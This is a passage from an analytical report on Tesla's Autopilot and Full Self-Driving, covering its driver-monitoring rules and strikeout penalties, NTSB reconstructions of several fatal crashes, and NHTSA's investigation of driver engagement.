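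Tesla also warns that a car on FSD can suddenly swerve when conditions look normal, so the driver can't use the list to tell when it is safe to relax. A car centred in a typical American motorway lane has less than a metre on each side, so if it moves sideways at one metre a second, it will cross the line in under a second.

Other warnings cover false and missed detections. Cruise control may brake for vehicles that do not exist. In its instructions for Autosteer, Tesla says the car may not detect emergency vehicle lights. The Dutch-market version of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* adds that the system may have limited visibility of objects because of their position or distance.

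Some of these limits affect ordinary journeys. The cruise control list includes tunnels, and the Australian site CarsGuide quotes Tesla staff telling a worried driver that they "strongly advise against using cruise control in tunnels". The lists include the failures Tesla anticipates, such as mistakes caused by glare, but don't give how often they happen.

### Hands on the wheel or hands free

The instructions for Autopilot and FSD differ most clearly on what drivers should do with their hands. In the 2017 Model S manual, Tesla called Autosteer "a hands-on feature" and told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times. Tesla still uses this wording for Autosteer and gives European Autopilot users the same instruction.

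For FSD, Tesla asks for a "fully attentive driver" and no longer requires constant contact with the wheel. It made this change gradually. In the May 2024 release notes for FSD 12.4, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2024.9.5* (2024), Tesla still told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, although the same update made the cabin camera the main check on their attention.

The Dutch-market manual defines attentiveness more specifically, as having eyes on the road and hands available to take over. The driver may rest both hands in their lap, but a message appears on the screen if their hands are occupied. Tesla also describes the requirement as having "at least one hand ready", so it is unclear whether the driver may hold a cup of coffee in the other.

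### From steering force to a cabin camera

When Autopilot arrived in 2015, the car checked for a driver by measuring torque, the turning force on the steering wheel. A hand holding the wheel slightly resisted its movement as it turned. If the car detected no resistance for long enough, it displayed a reminder.

The method could wrongly register an attentive driver as absent, because two hands resting evenly on either side of the wheel may produce almost no turning force. In 2018 Tesla changed the reminder from "Hold Steering Wheel" to "Apply light force to steering wheel", according to the release notes in Not Tesla App's *Statistics Overview*. Tesla said the new wording better described how the car detected hands and would make the alert appear less often.

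Engadget's *Tesla update activates the in-car camera for driver monitoring* reports that Musk had rejected eye tracking as "ineffective", but in 2021 Tesla began using the camera above the rear-view mirror to detect inattention. Tesla had already removed some owners from the FSD beta for not paying enough attention, according to Electrek (2021), but the car had not warned drivers when they weren't watching the road. The 2021 update added that warning.

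The camera became the main check for FSD with version 12.4 in May 2024. At first, this required a clear and continuous view of the driver's eyes. If the driver wore sunglasses or a low hat, or the cabin was too dark, the car used both the camera and steering force. Later that year, according to Tessie's *Version 2024.21.5*, the camera also needed a clear view of the driver's arms, and otherwise the car relied mainly on steering force.

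In its current US manual, Tesla says the camera can monitor a driver in sunglasses and does not need a full view of the eyes. Tesla does not explain what the software uses instead, though head position is a likely substitute. If the camera can't clearly see the driver's hands and arms, the car periodically prompts the driver to apply slight force to the wheel. Drivers can't turn the monitoring off, but some defeat the checks. Tesla may permanently disable FSD on a car if it finds a device made for that purpose.

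### From the first alert to a suspension

The current warning sequence starts when the driver repeatedly looks away from the road. The car displays "Please pay attention to the road" until the driver looks back. It also gives a reminder if the camera detects a handheld device.

If the driver keeps ignoring these messages or the requests to apply force to the wheel, the warnings escalate. The manual does not give the number of seconds between stages, and the 2024 release notes say only that escalation depends on the nature and frequency of the inattention. Tesla's documents therefore don't show how long a driver can look at a phone before the first warning, or whether that time is shorter at 70 mph than in a traffic queue.

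A driver who ignores the escalated warnings loses FSD for the rest of the drive, which Tesla calls a strikeout. If the driver still does not steer, the car sounds a continuous chime, turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop. An older Model 3 manual describes nearly the same sequence from when Autosteer checked only for hands on the wheel. The instructions do not mention pulling over, so a driver who has fainted on a motorway may end up stopped in a traffic lane.

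The car gives a separate alert when the system can't steer. In the US, this is a chime with the message "Take over immediately". The car can give the alert only if it detects the problem.

After five strikeouts, Tesla suspends FSD and Autosteer for a week. Tesla counts strikeouts per car, so those of anyone who borrows it are included. During the suspension, the driver can still use cruise control, and emergency features such as automatic braking stay on. Voluntarily taking over from FSD never counts as a strikeout. This is sensible because a penalty would discourage drivers from intervening early.

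Tesla has eased these penalties. Under update 2022.44.30.5, five forced disengagements led to a two-week suspension from FSD Beta, according to InsideEVs. By May 2024 the suspension was about a week, and Tesla removed one strikeout for every seven days without another. Tesla North's *Tesla Lowers Autopilot and FSD Strike Forgiveness Window to 3.5 Days* (2025) reported that Tesla had halved this period and allowed only three strikeouts in cars without a cabin camera.

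The halving makes a large difference to a habitually inattentive driver. Suppose someone gets a strikeout every fourth day, starting on day 1. Under the seven-day rule, none would expire, and the fifth would bring a week's suspension on day 17. Under the present rule, each strikeout expires before the next one, so the driver could have about 90 forced disengagements a year without being suspended. The shorter period also helps attentive drivers whom the camera has wrongly flagged, but Tesla has not published how often that happens.

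### What the checks miss

Steering force is evidence that a hand is on the wheel, but a driver can hold the wheel correctly while reading a message on a phone in the other hand. The camera is better at catching this because it checks where the driver is looking, without requiring any action from the driver. But it can also trigger warnings for useful glances. For example, in its instructions for Auto Lane Change, Tesla tells drivers to check the surrounding area and monitor the touchscreen, both of which involve looking away from the road ahead.

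Neither check can establish that the driver has understood the scene. For example, a car may approach a junction where the signal for the turning lane is green but the signal for its own lane is red. If the driver is looking at the wrong signal, or thinking about work, the camera still records eyes on the road. The driver would pass both checks and might not brake when the car fails to stop. Experiments on how often people look without noticing are covered later.

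The checks also do not measure whether a driver can react in time, which matters more now that Tesla promotes FSD to older people. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a July 2026 Tesla video in which a 93-year-old woman uses FSD to visit family and run errands. The article also cites a University of Iowa study in which drivers aged 75 to 84 were more likely than those aged 45 to 64 to be at fault in crashes at traffic signals. The study's lead author suggested that declining vision or slower reactions might explain this.

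Brian White, a personal injury lawyer whom Osmonbekov interviewed, argues that the people who would benefit most from a self-driving car are often the least able to supervise one. The argument is strong for someone who could not drive safely without FSD, since that person could not safely take over either. It is weaker for an older person who drives adequately and would drive anyway, because FSD might prevent some of their mistakes. The Iowa study was about crashes in general, not about supervising FSD, so it does not show which effect is larger.

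### Reduced prompts and the 2023 order

In June 2023 CNBC reported on an Autopilot setting that let drivers keep their hands off the wheel for long periods. A security researcher had named it "Elon mode", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Tesla ordered by regulators to address new issue over Autopilot* (2023).

NHTSA responded on 26 July with an order for information. Donaldson (2023), the agency's acting chief counsel, wrote in the covering letter that the setting had reached consumer vehicles and that more drivers might try to activate it now that it was public. NHTSA was concerned that fewer prompts could make drivers less attentive.

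The order gave Tesla until 25 August to answer under oath. NHTSA asked how many customers' cars contained the setting, how many had it switched on, and how long Autopilot could then run without a prompt. It also asked why Tesla had put the setting in customers' cars, and demanded reports of any crashes or near misses. Tesla faced penalties of up to $26,315 a day if it did not respond fully.

The order shows that NHTSA considered the setting a possible safety problem, but not that the setting had caused a crash or that many customers had used it. The order was part of a wider investigation that led to a recall in December 2023 and to NHTSA's finding that Autopilot's checks were too weak.

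Five months after that recall, FSD 12.4 reduced steering-wheel prompts for ordinary customers, and Tesla replaced them with continuous monitoring by the camera. It is unclear from NHTSA's order whether the camera was still checking drivers with the 2023 setting, because NHTSA defined that setting only by the missing steering prompts and asked Tesla what other warnings changed with it.

### Musk's remarks on texting

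In November 2025 Musk told investors that Tesla would look closely at the safety statistics but "will allow you to text and drive essentially", as Sylhet Mirror's *Is texting behind the wheel of a self-driving Tesla crazy?* quotes him. When an X user asked on 4 December whether FSD 14.2.1 allowed texting, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." Fortune (2025) and Electrek's *Elon Musk claims Tesla FSD drivers can now text and drive* quote this reply.

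The remark most plausibly meant that the car had become more tolerant of phone use in some traffic, such as a slow queue. Tesla did not respond when asked to clarify it, and has not published the traffic conditions in which the software tolerates phone use or how long a glance it allows.

In its manual, Tesla tells US drivers not to use handheld devices while using Autopilot features, which include FSD. In release notes from October 2026, listed in Tessie's *2026.38.5.10 release notes & statistics*, it still tells FSD drivers to remain attentive and not to "become complacent."

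Texting while driving is also illegal in Washington, D.C., and every state except Montana, according to EVXL's *Elon Musk Says Tesla FSD Allows Texting While Driving Despite 49-State Ban* (2025). A driver can still get a ticket for texting even if the Tesla gives no warning.

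## Crash reconstructions

The NTSB's reports on four Autopilot crashes between 2016 and 2019 are the most detailed public accounts of what the software and the driver did before impact. All four cars combined cameras with radar and ran much older software than today's FSD, so the details do not apply directly to a new Tesla. Each report gives a probable cause, which can include failures by several people and organisations. The NTSB does not decide who is legally at fault, and federal law bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages over the crash.

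### Williston: a hazard outside the design

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Model S was heading east on US-27A near Williston, Florida, at 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit. A truck coming the other way turned left across its path. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof and killed the driver.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the car never registered the truck as either a moving hazard or a stationary object. Autopilot did not slow down, and neither the collision warning nor automatic emergency braking activated, although both were available. The driver's last recorded action was to raise the cruising speed to 74 mph, 1 minute 51 seconds before the impact, and he did not brake or steer after that.

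The driver had time to see the truck and stop. NHTSA's *Investigation* (2017), the report that closed the agency's defect inquiry, estimated that the truck should have been visible for at least seven seconds. At 74 mph, the car covered about 230 metres in that time. A driver who takes a second and a half to react and then brakes hard needs roughly 130 metres to stop from that speed.

Why the driver did not react is unknown. Fortune (2016) reported early evidence that he may have been watching a film. The NTSB found no proof that any of his devices was in use, but damage to his phone and one laptop left its check inconclusive. Autopilot was on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, and in that time the car detected force on the steering wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed a reminder seven times and sounded a chime six times, but a touch of the wheel was enough to restart the warning sequence.

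The software missed the truck because Tesla and its suppliers had not designed it to detect vehicles crossing the car's path. Emergency braking required the camera and the radar to detect the same vehicle. The camera's software was trained on pictures of the rear ends of vehicles, so the side of a trailer was not a valid target. The radar looked for vehicles moving in the same direction as the Tesla. In NHTSA's track tests, a Model S and a Mercedes C300 avoided most rear-end crashes, but neither responded effectively to a realistic dummy vehicle crossing its path. The agency also surveyed a dozen carmakers, and none said it had designed emergency braking for crossing traffic.

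In the Williston crash, Autopilot missed the crossing truck because of how it was designed, and it could drive into such a truck even when working as its engineers intended. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the Tesla driver's inattention due to overreliance on Autopilot. It added that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting the Tesla driver disengage from driving for long periods.

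### The white trailer and the bright sky

Tesla had offered a different explanation in June 2016, in a statement reproduced in Jalopnik's *The First Fatal Crash In A Self-Driving Car Has Happened*. The company said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the trailer's white side against a brightly lit sky.

Low contrast explains the NTSB's evidence poorly, although it can cause problems for cameras. The sun was high and behind the car, and a witness who had been following the truck said glare was not a problem. Brightness also can't explain why the radar did not help, because radar does not depend on daylight. Even with perfect contrast, the camera software was unlikely to accept the side of a trailer as a target. The NTSB concluded that the system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck".

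Low contrast may still have played a part, but investigators could not check because the images they recovered from the car came from an earlier, unrelated event. Tesla's account suggests that unusual light caused the crash, though the same crash might have happened with a dark trailer under a grey sky. A better camera can help with poor contrast, but it does not help much if the software ignores the sides of trucks.

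### Why radar ignored stationary objects

Radar measures how fast an object is getting closer. If a Tesla is travelling at 70 mph, a car ahead doing 60 mph closes at 10 mph and is easy to pick out. A stopped truck is harder to pick out because it closes at 70 mph, the same speed as road signs, bridges and every other fixed object. Even the bottom of a soda can on the road can appear on radar as a large, dangerous object, according to Tesla's description in Fortune (2016).

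Because the radar measured height poorly, it had particular trouble distinguishing bridges from obstacles in the road. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Upgrade Will Make Radar A Primary Control Sensor* (2016) quotes a Tesla post explaining that navigation data and GPS were not accurate enough to tell whether the car would pass under an object, and that by the time the slope of the road made this clear, it was too late to brake. Braking for every such signal would have made the car very unpleasant to drive and endangered the traffic behind it. Engineers therefore often made the software discount stationary objects unless the camera confirmed them.

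The software can treat a crossing trailer as part of the roadside, even if the radar gets a strong echo from it. Because the trailer moves sideways, it barely approaches the Tesla through its own motion. The closing speed is therefore almost exactly the Tesla's own speed, as it would be for a stationary object straight ahead.

Tesla tried to solve this in September 2016 with version 8 of its software. According to Tech.co's *Elon Musk on Tesla’s Autopilot 8.0*, Tesla said that radar could now act as a main sensor without the camera's confirmation. Cars would first record the positions of signs, bridges and other fixed objects. If several cars drove safely past one of them, Tesla would add it to a list of harmless objects. Once the data showed that false braking would be rare, cars would begin to brake mildly for radar objects that were not on the list. A trailer across the road would not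 be on it, so the method could in principle have helped at Williston.

### Culver City: a stopped fire truck

On the morning of 22 January 2018, a Model S running software from December 2017 was in the carpool lane of Interstate 405 in Culver City, California. A fire truck stood diagonally across the lane ahead with its lights flashing, protecting the scene of an earlier crash. The NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019) gives the sequence:

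| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 to 4 seconds | The Tesla followed a large vehicle at 21 mph as the gap shrank from 148 to 108 feet |
| 4 to 3 seconds | The vehicle ahead moved into the next lane, revealing the fire truck |
| 3 seconds to impact | With no vehicle to follow, the Tesla accelerated towards its set speed of 80 mph |
| 0.49 seconds | The car detected a stationary object and sounded a warning |
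| Impact | The Tesla hit the fire truck at 31 mph without braking |

The car did not detect the stopped vehicle until the last half-second. Its emergency braking was meant to detect stopped vehicles ahead, but not crossing trucks like the one at Williston. Tesla told the NTSB that the braking still needed the camera and radar to agree, and that an unusual vehicle shape could delay or prevent recognition. The radar changes Tesla had announced 16 months earlier, in 2016, had therefore not removed the need for agreement in this car's emergency braking.

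The warning came too late to help, because the car was by then less than 7 metres from the truck. The Tesla covered about 35 metres in the last three seconds before the crash. An attentive driver who reacted within a second and a half and braked hard could have stopped in about 25 metres, even with the car accelerating at first.

The driver, who was unhurt, said he had been looking ahead but never saw the fire truck. He had been eating a bagel and drinking coffee, and he told a police officer that the radio had distracted him. A witness in the next lane thought the driver was looking down at a phone or similar device. Phone records ruled out calls and texts but could not show whether he was using an app.

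Autopilot detected no force on the wheel in the 3 minutes 41 seconds before the crash. It gave no warning because traffic had slowed below 25 mph, and at that speed the software allowed ten minutes without hands on the wheel. The driver said he usually rested a hand lightly on the wheel, which the sensor may have missed, so the figure does not prove that he never touched it.

The NTSB blamed the Culver City crash on the driver's inattention and overreliance on Autopilot, his use of the system against Tesla's guidance, and Autopilot's design, which let him disengage from driving. The crash was an early case among the collisions with stopped emergency vehicles that NHTSA later investigated.

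### Delray Beach: a second trailer

At 6:17 a.m. on 1 March 2019, a Model 3 was travelling south on US 441 in Delray Beach, Florida, at 69 mph. A truck leaving a farm's private road slowed at a stop sign but did not stop, and began to cross the highway at about 11 mph. The Tesla hit the side of the trailer just behind its midpoint and went underneath, losing its roof, as in the Williston crash. The driver died. He had not braked or steered away, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*.

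The driver had less time than the man at Williston. At 11 mph, a truck of ordinary length would have been in the Tesla's lane for about three seconds before the middle of its trailer got there. That is enough time to brake hard but probably not to stop from 69 mph. A driver watching the junction might have noticed earlier, though, that the truck was not stopping.

The crash is strong evidence that Tesla had not solved the crossing-trailer problem. The car was a newer model with later sensors than the one at Williston, and Tesla had announced its radar changes two and a half years earlier, in 2016. Yet the recorded speed shows no sign that the car slowed for the trailer. One crash cannot show that the changes never worked, because NTSB crash reports leave out cars that braked in time. But it does show that people were wrong to conclude from the announcement that Autopilot would now stop for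 a crossing truck.

The Delray Beach crash is also evidence that a bright sky does not explain all such crashes. It happened about half an hour before sunrise, so the sky behind the trailer was not brightly lit.

Version 8 had also tightened the reminders to hold the wheel, but they could do little in such a case. On a divided highway at more than 45 mph, the first reminder came after two minutes without hands on the wheel, or three minutes if the car was following another. At 69 mph, a car travels more than two miles in two minutes. When the NTSB reported on Williston in 2017, a new United Nations rule for lane-keeping systems was about to require a warning after 15 seconds.

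Tesla has since replaced this design. The occupancy network was meant to address this kind of failure because it does not have to recognise a vehicle. The two trailer crashes show why such a network is useful, but they involved the earlier design, so they are not evidence of how well the network works.

### Roads Autopilot was not meant for

The drivers at Williston and Delray Beach were both using Autopilot on roads with crossing traffic. Tesla's 2016 manual described Autosteer as a feature for highways and limited-access roads, which drivers enter and leave by ramps, but the software worked wherever it could detect lane markings. It classed US-27A as a preferred road and would have allowed speeds up to 90 mph there.

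In a separate statement on the Williston crash, NTSB member Christopher Hart added that the manual was ambiguous because US-27A is arguably a highway, and that very few owners read the manual. He also objected to the name Autopilot because the public may conclude that the car needs no attention, whereas airline pilots know they still have a crucial role when the autopilot is on.

The NTSB pointed out that the car's GPS and map data could identify the type of road. In 2017 it recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers restrict Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for, and that NHTSA develop a way to verify that they had. Neither had happened by the time of the Delray Beach crash, and the NTSB listed Tesla's failure to limit the system and NHTSA's failure to develop a check as contributing causes.

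NHTSA closed its investigation of the Williston crash in January 2017 without finding a defect, because the emergency braking matched the industry's best at the time and Autopilot required a fully attentive driver. The agency accepted that manufacturers must also design for inattentive drivers, but judged that Tesla had considered likely misuse and dealt with the unreasonable risk.

The agencies disagreed more about what Tesla should have prevented than about what happened. NHTSA's position on braking was reasonable, since no competitor's car would have stopped either. Its position on misuse was weaker, because the car had records of the driver ignoring the road for minutes at a time on a type of road the manual excluded. Tesla could have acted on both the inattention and the type of road.

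Blocking Autopilot on roads with crossing traffic would have kept it off at the Williston and Delray Beach crash sites. The same restriction would not work for FSD, which Tesla offers on nearly every road, so either FSD or the driver has to detect a crossing truck.

### Mountain View: the wrong lane

The crash on 23 March 2018 happened on a motorway, so a road restriction would also not have prevented it. A Model X was heading south in a carpool lane on US-101 in Mountain View, California. The lane to its left split off towards an exit, leaving a paved triangle, called a gore, between the two lanes, with a concrete barrier at the far end. The Tesla moved left into the gore and hit the crash cushion in front of the barrier at about 71 mph. The driver died of his injuries.

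The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* attributes the steering to Autopilot's "system limitations". The software probably misread the lane. The painted lines on either side of a gore, the triangle of pavement between a through lane and an exit lane, spread apart much like the edges of a widening lane. If the software follows the exit lane's line, the center of the apparent lane shifts left, and a car that stays centered drives into the gore.

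At Mountain View the car moved out of its lane, which gave an attentive driver a cue to take the wheel. The car at Williston had held its course, so only someone looking at the road could have known that anything was wrong. The NTSB concluded that the Mountain View driver did not respond because he was distracted, probably by a game on his phone, and relied too much on Autopilot. It also named Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing cause.

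The outcome was worse because an earlier crash had damaged the crash cushion. The highway patrol had not reported the damage, and the state had been slow to repair such equipment. The NTSB considered the repair problem serious enough to send California a recommendation before finishing the investigation.

The NTSB made nine more recommendations in its final report, according to CollisionWeek's *NTSB Says Tesla Crash Investigation Demonstrates Limitations of Today's ADAS Systems* (2020). The recipients included NHTSA, SAE International, the federal workplace safety agency and the makers of portable electronic devices. The NTSB also addressed Apple separately. The Truth About Cars' *NTSB* (2020) reported that the driver was an Apple software engineer. In one recommendation, which NHTSA (2020) quoted in a reply, the NTSB asked the agency to expand the forward collision avoidance tests in its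 new-car rating programme.

In all four crashes, the NTSB found that Autopilot's design had allowed the driver to stop paying attention. In 2017, the agency had asked Tesla and five other manufacturers for better ways to sense whether drivers were engaged. By August 2019, all of them except Tesla had replied with their plans.

### Katy: engaged and overridden

On 19 June 2026, a 2025 Model 3 left a residential road in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman who lived there. The driver told deputies that he had been using an automated driving system, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026).

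The NTSB's preliminary findings, published in July, support part of that statement. *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the driver had engaged FSD but overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone. The findings confirmed what Tesla's Elluswamy had posted in June.

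Pressing the accelerator does not switch FSD off, so FSD could have been on, as the driver said, even if he made the car speed up. The preliminary findings do not establish why he pressed the pedal. He may have done it deliberately, mistaken it for the brake or had a medical problem. The findings also do not establish what FSD was doing with the steering, or whether the car should have limited the acceleration with a house ahead. The last question is fair because by 2017 Tesla had added a feature to its cars to reduce the harm from pedal mistakes.

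The police arrested the driver for manslaughter on 1 July. He had not entered a plea by mid-July, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026). The victim's family has sued Tesla. NHTSA and the NTSB are both investigating, and the NTSB said in its July statement that it had not yet determined the probable cause. The evidence so far points to the driver's use of the accelerator and gives no reason to think that FSD misread the road.

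### New Jersey: engaged and redacted

Much less is public about a crash on Route 55 in Vineland, New Jersey, on 22 August 2026. The state police said the driver of a southbound Tesla lost control, ran off the left side of the road, crossed the grass median and hit a tree. The car then entered the northbound lanes and struck a Chevrolet SUV, killing the SUV's 68-year-old driver.

Neither the police nor the early news coverage mentioned driver assistance. In *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, Lambert (2026) matched the crash to a report Tesla had filed with NHTSA under the Standing General Order. The report lists the car as a 2021 Model Y and the system's status as "Verified Engaged". The public version is redacted, and Lambert's headline does not specify whether the system was Autopilot or FSD.

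The filing is good evidence that one of the systems was on shortly before the crash, since Tesla had no reason to overstate this. It does not show that the system steered the car off the road. Because the order covers the 30 seconds before a crash, the driver could have taken over and then lost control himself. The software could also have let the car drift left without him reacting, or he could have swerved to correct its mistake. The police account that he lost control fits more than one of these possibilities. An investigator would need the steering, pedal and system records from those 30 seconds to tell them apart.

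### What case reports leave out

The vehicle data used in crash reconstructions usually comes from Tesla. After the Williston crash, the NTSB had to rely on the company to retrieve and interpret the car's data because no commercial tool could read it. Tesla supplied 53 kinds of measurement covering 42 hours. After the Culver City crash, Tesla downloaded the data wirelessly and gave it to investigators, but the camera data was not available. Investigators can check such records against witness accounts, skid marks and vehicle damage, but these seldom show what the software detected. The NTSB concluded that outsiders could not verify this kind of data without the manufacturer, and asked for a standard set of measurements that investigators could read themselves.

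Tesla's data is still far more reliable than a driver's memory. The Culver City driver told investigators that he had set the cruise control to 65 mph, but the car had recorded 80. However, Tesla has the evidence first, even when its own product is under investigation. In the Katy case, Elluswamy could tell the public about the accelerator weeks before the NTSB confirmed it. In the New Jersey case, the public has little more than one status entry.

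Even a perfect reconstruction cannot show how often a failure happens. The NTSB investigates only a limited number of highway crashes (Consumer Reports, 2019). Since 2016, NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations of Tesla crashes in which it suspected that driver assistance was on, and about two dozen people died in those crashes, according to Shepardson. Neither agency's files include the cases in which Autopilot braked for a trailer or a driver corrected its mistake.

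In its statement after the Williston crash, Tesla compared one known death in just over 130 million Autopilot miles with one in every 94 million miles for all American vehicles. One death is too few to support that comparison. If Autopilot's true rate had equaled the American average, there would have been a one-in-four chance of covering 130 million miles before the first death. In 2017 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA make manufacturers report the miles driven with these systems as well as the crashes, but under the Standing General Order NHTSA still collects only the crashes.

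## The federal investigation of driver engagement

The fire truck in Culver City was one of many stopped emergency vehicles that Teslas have hit. On 13 August 2021 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE21020, after finding eleven such crashes since January 2018. The crashes had injured 17 people and killed one. The investigation ran until April 2024. It led to a recall of more than two million cars, mainly because drivers had failed to stay engaged and Autopilot had done little to prevent this.

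### Stopped emergency vehicles

Most of the eleven crashes happened after dark, at scenes marked with flashing lights, flares, cones or an illuminated arrow board, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021). Autopilot or cruise control was on in every Tesla as it approached. NHTSA planned to examine how well the cars responded to obstacles, which roads Autopilot operated on, and how Tesla kept drivers engaged. It also requested data from twelve other manufacturers.

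In June 2022 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22002. By then it had added six crashes and dropped one, in which the struck vehicle was parked out of traffic with its lights off. All 16 remaining crashes were on controlled-access highways, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022). Tesla designed Autosteer for these highways, so restricting it to them would have prevented none of the crashes.

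In most of the 16 crashes, the collision warning activated just before impact, and in about half, the car's emergency braking intervened. The cars had therefore often detected the obstacle, but too late to prevent a collision. In the crashes with video, the scene would have been visible to the driver for an average of eight seconds before impact.

NHTSA had detailed data for eleven of the crashes. None of those drivers took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, yet the cars had recorded hands on the wheel in all eleven. Only two drivers had received an attention alert in the last five minutes, so the cars' monitoring systems had apparently detected most of the drivers as meeting Tesla's requirements.

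### Hands on the wheel in 37 of 43 crashes

The agency also examined 191 Tesla crashes of many kinds in detail. It set aside 85 because another vehicle or some other outside factor had contributed or there was too little evidence. In about half of the other 106, the driver failed to intervene when necessary or intervened ineffectively. In about a quarter, the main factor appeared to be using Autopilot in conditions the manual warned about, such as snow or roads with crossing traffic.

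Detailed logs were available for 43 of the 106 crashes. In 37 of those 43, the driver's hands were on the wheel in the last second before the crash. This is a serious problem for a system that checks attention through steering force, because a driver about to crash would usually have passed the check. Fortune (2023) reported that experts had already called the method ineffective.

The figure for drivers with their hands on the wheel includes any driver who looked up and grabbed it in the last second. The emergency-vehicle crashes are better evidence, because those drivers had received almost no alerts in the minutes before impact.

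It also does not show that holding the wheel is useless. Suppose Autopilot drivers hold the wheel for 95% of their miles but in only 37 of 43 crashes (86%). Drivers with their hands off would then be crashing about three times as often per mile as those with their hands on. Nobody outside Tesla knows the real share of miles, but holding the wheel may well help.

In the same document, NHTSA wrote that a driver's misuse of a system does not rule out a defect, particularly if the system's design makes the misuse foreseeable. This principle was not new. The agency had closed its Williston investigation in 2017 after judging that Tesla had dealt with the foreseeable misuse, but by 2022 it had far more crashes to consider.

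### How NHTSA sorted 956 crashes

For the engineering analysis, NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. It examined 446 of them, from January 2018 to August 2022, in detail, using video, data logs and event data recorders, which store a car's speed and controls around a crash. The other 510 came from Standing General Order reports over the following year. For these the agency relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts, with video and logs for only some of them. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the results:

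| Group | Detailed review | Later reports | Total | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 143 | 68 | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 53 | 92 | 145 | 0 |
| Driver cancelled Autosteer, apparently by accident | 55 | 56 | 111 | 0 |
| FSD Beta crash | 15 | 60 | 75 | 1 |
| Too little evidence | 66 | 65 | 131 | 4 |
| Another vehicle at fault | 83 | 82 | 165 | 4 |
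| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 31 | 50 | 81 | 7 |
| Other | 0 | 37 | 37 | 0 |

The first three groups make up the 467 crashes on which NHTSA based its findings. AARP, the American organisation for older people, reported that NHTSA's recall letter to Tesla focused on 322 crashes, which equals the 211 frontal crashes plus the 111 involving accidental cancellations.

NHTSA grouped the 467 crashes by what happened, and the software's role differs from group to group, so the total is not a count of crashes that Autopilot caused. When a car slides on a wet road, even an attentive driver may have only a moment to respond. The mistake may have been to use Autosteer in heavy rain at all, and an unaided driver going at the same speed might have slid too.

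The accidental cancellations are more clearly a design problem. A driver reaching for a bottle, for example, might pull the wheel slightly and switch off Autosteer. The cruise control keeps the car at 65 mph, so it still feels as though Autopilot is driving. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA examined in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering.

In the frontal crashes, both the software and the driver failed to respond properly. These crashes include the ones involving emergency vehicles. Thirteen of the 467 crashes were fatal, killing 14 people, and all 13 were frontal. The frontal category does not distinguish a car that missed an obstacle from one that detected it and braked too late, so it can't be used to measure perception errors.

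The 956 crashes also don't give a crash rate. Tesla learns of crashes mainly when an airbag or a similar safety device goes off, and only 18% of crashes reported to American police in 2021 set off an airbag. A damaged antenna or a poor mobile connection can stop the data from reaching Tesla. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that were missing from Tesla's remote data.

### Five seconds at 70 mph

The strongest evidence that drivers were not engaged is the time they had. For 109 of the 143 frontal crashes in the detailed review, NHTSA could estimate how long an engaged driver would have been able to see the hazard before impact:

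| Hazard visible for | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

In 59 of the 109 crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to respond. At 70 mph, or about 31 metres a second, a car covers 156 metres in that time. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car travels 47 metres before the brakes come on. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, takes another 70 metres. The car stops in about 117 metres, with almost 40 to spare.

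Many drivers braked or steered too late, or not at all. Among 135 incidents with suitable data, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than one second before impact, and 78% either did not steer or steered that late. At least 60% therefore did neither until the last second, if at all. A car travelling at 70 mph that starts braking one second from an obstacle, or 31 metres away, still hits it at about 52 mph.

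The same calculation shows that some of the crashes were probably unavoidable by braking. A driver at 70 mph needs to see a stationary obstacle about 3.7 seconds before reaching it in order to stop, so the 42 crashes in the two-to-five-second group may or may not have been avoidable. With only two seconds, an alert driver would slow from 70 to about 62 mph before impact. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the report that closed the case, describes all 211 frontal crashes as leaving an attentive driver adequate time to "avoid or mitigate" the collision, though for the fastest crashes that claim rests largely on mitigation rather than avoidance.

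A driver who reacts late was not necessarily looking away. The driver may have watched a stopped truck get closer and waited for the car to brake, as it had hundreds of times before. That is still a failure of supervision. The sample contains only crashes, so these percentages do not describe Autopilot drivers in general.

One of NHTSA's examples closely resembles the crashes at Williston and Delray Beach. In July 2023, a 2023 Model Y travelling at highway speed on a rural road in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a turning tractor-trailer in a fatal crash. NHTSA inspected the car and the site and concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it. Seven years after Williston, drivers could still use Autopilot on roads with crossing traffic, like this one.

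### The "industry outlier" judgment

NHTSA compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" because Autopilot combined weak monitoring of the driver with a system that did much of the driving and was easy to switch on in many places. Weak monitoring matters less when a system works only on a few mapped motorways or constantly needs the driver's help.

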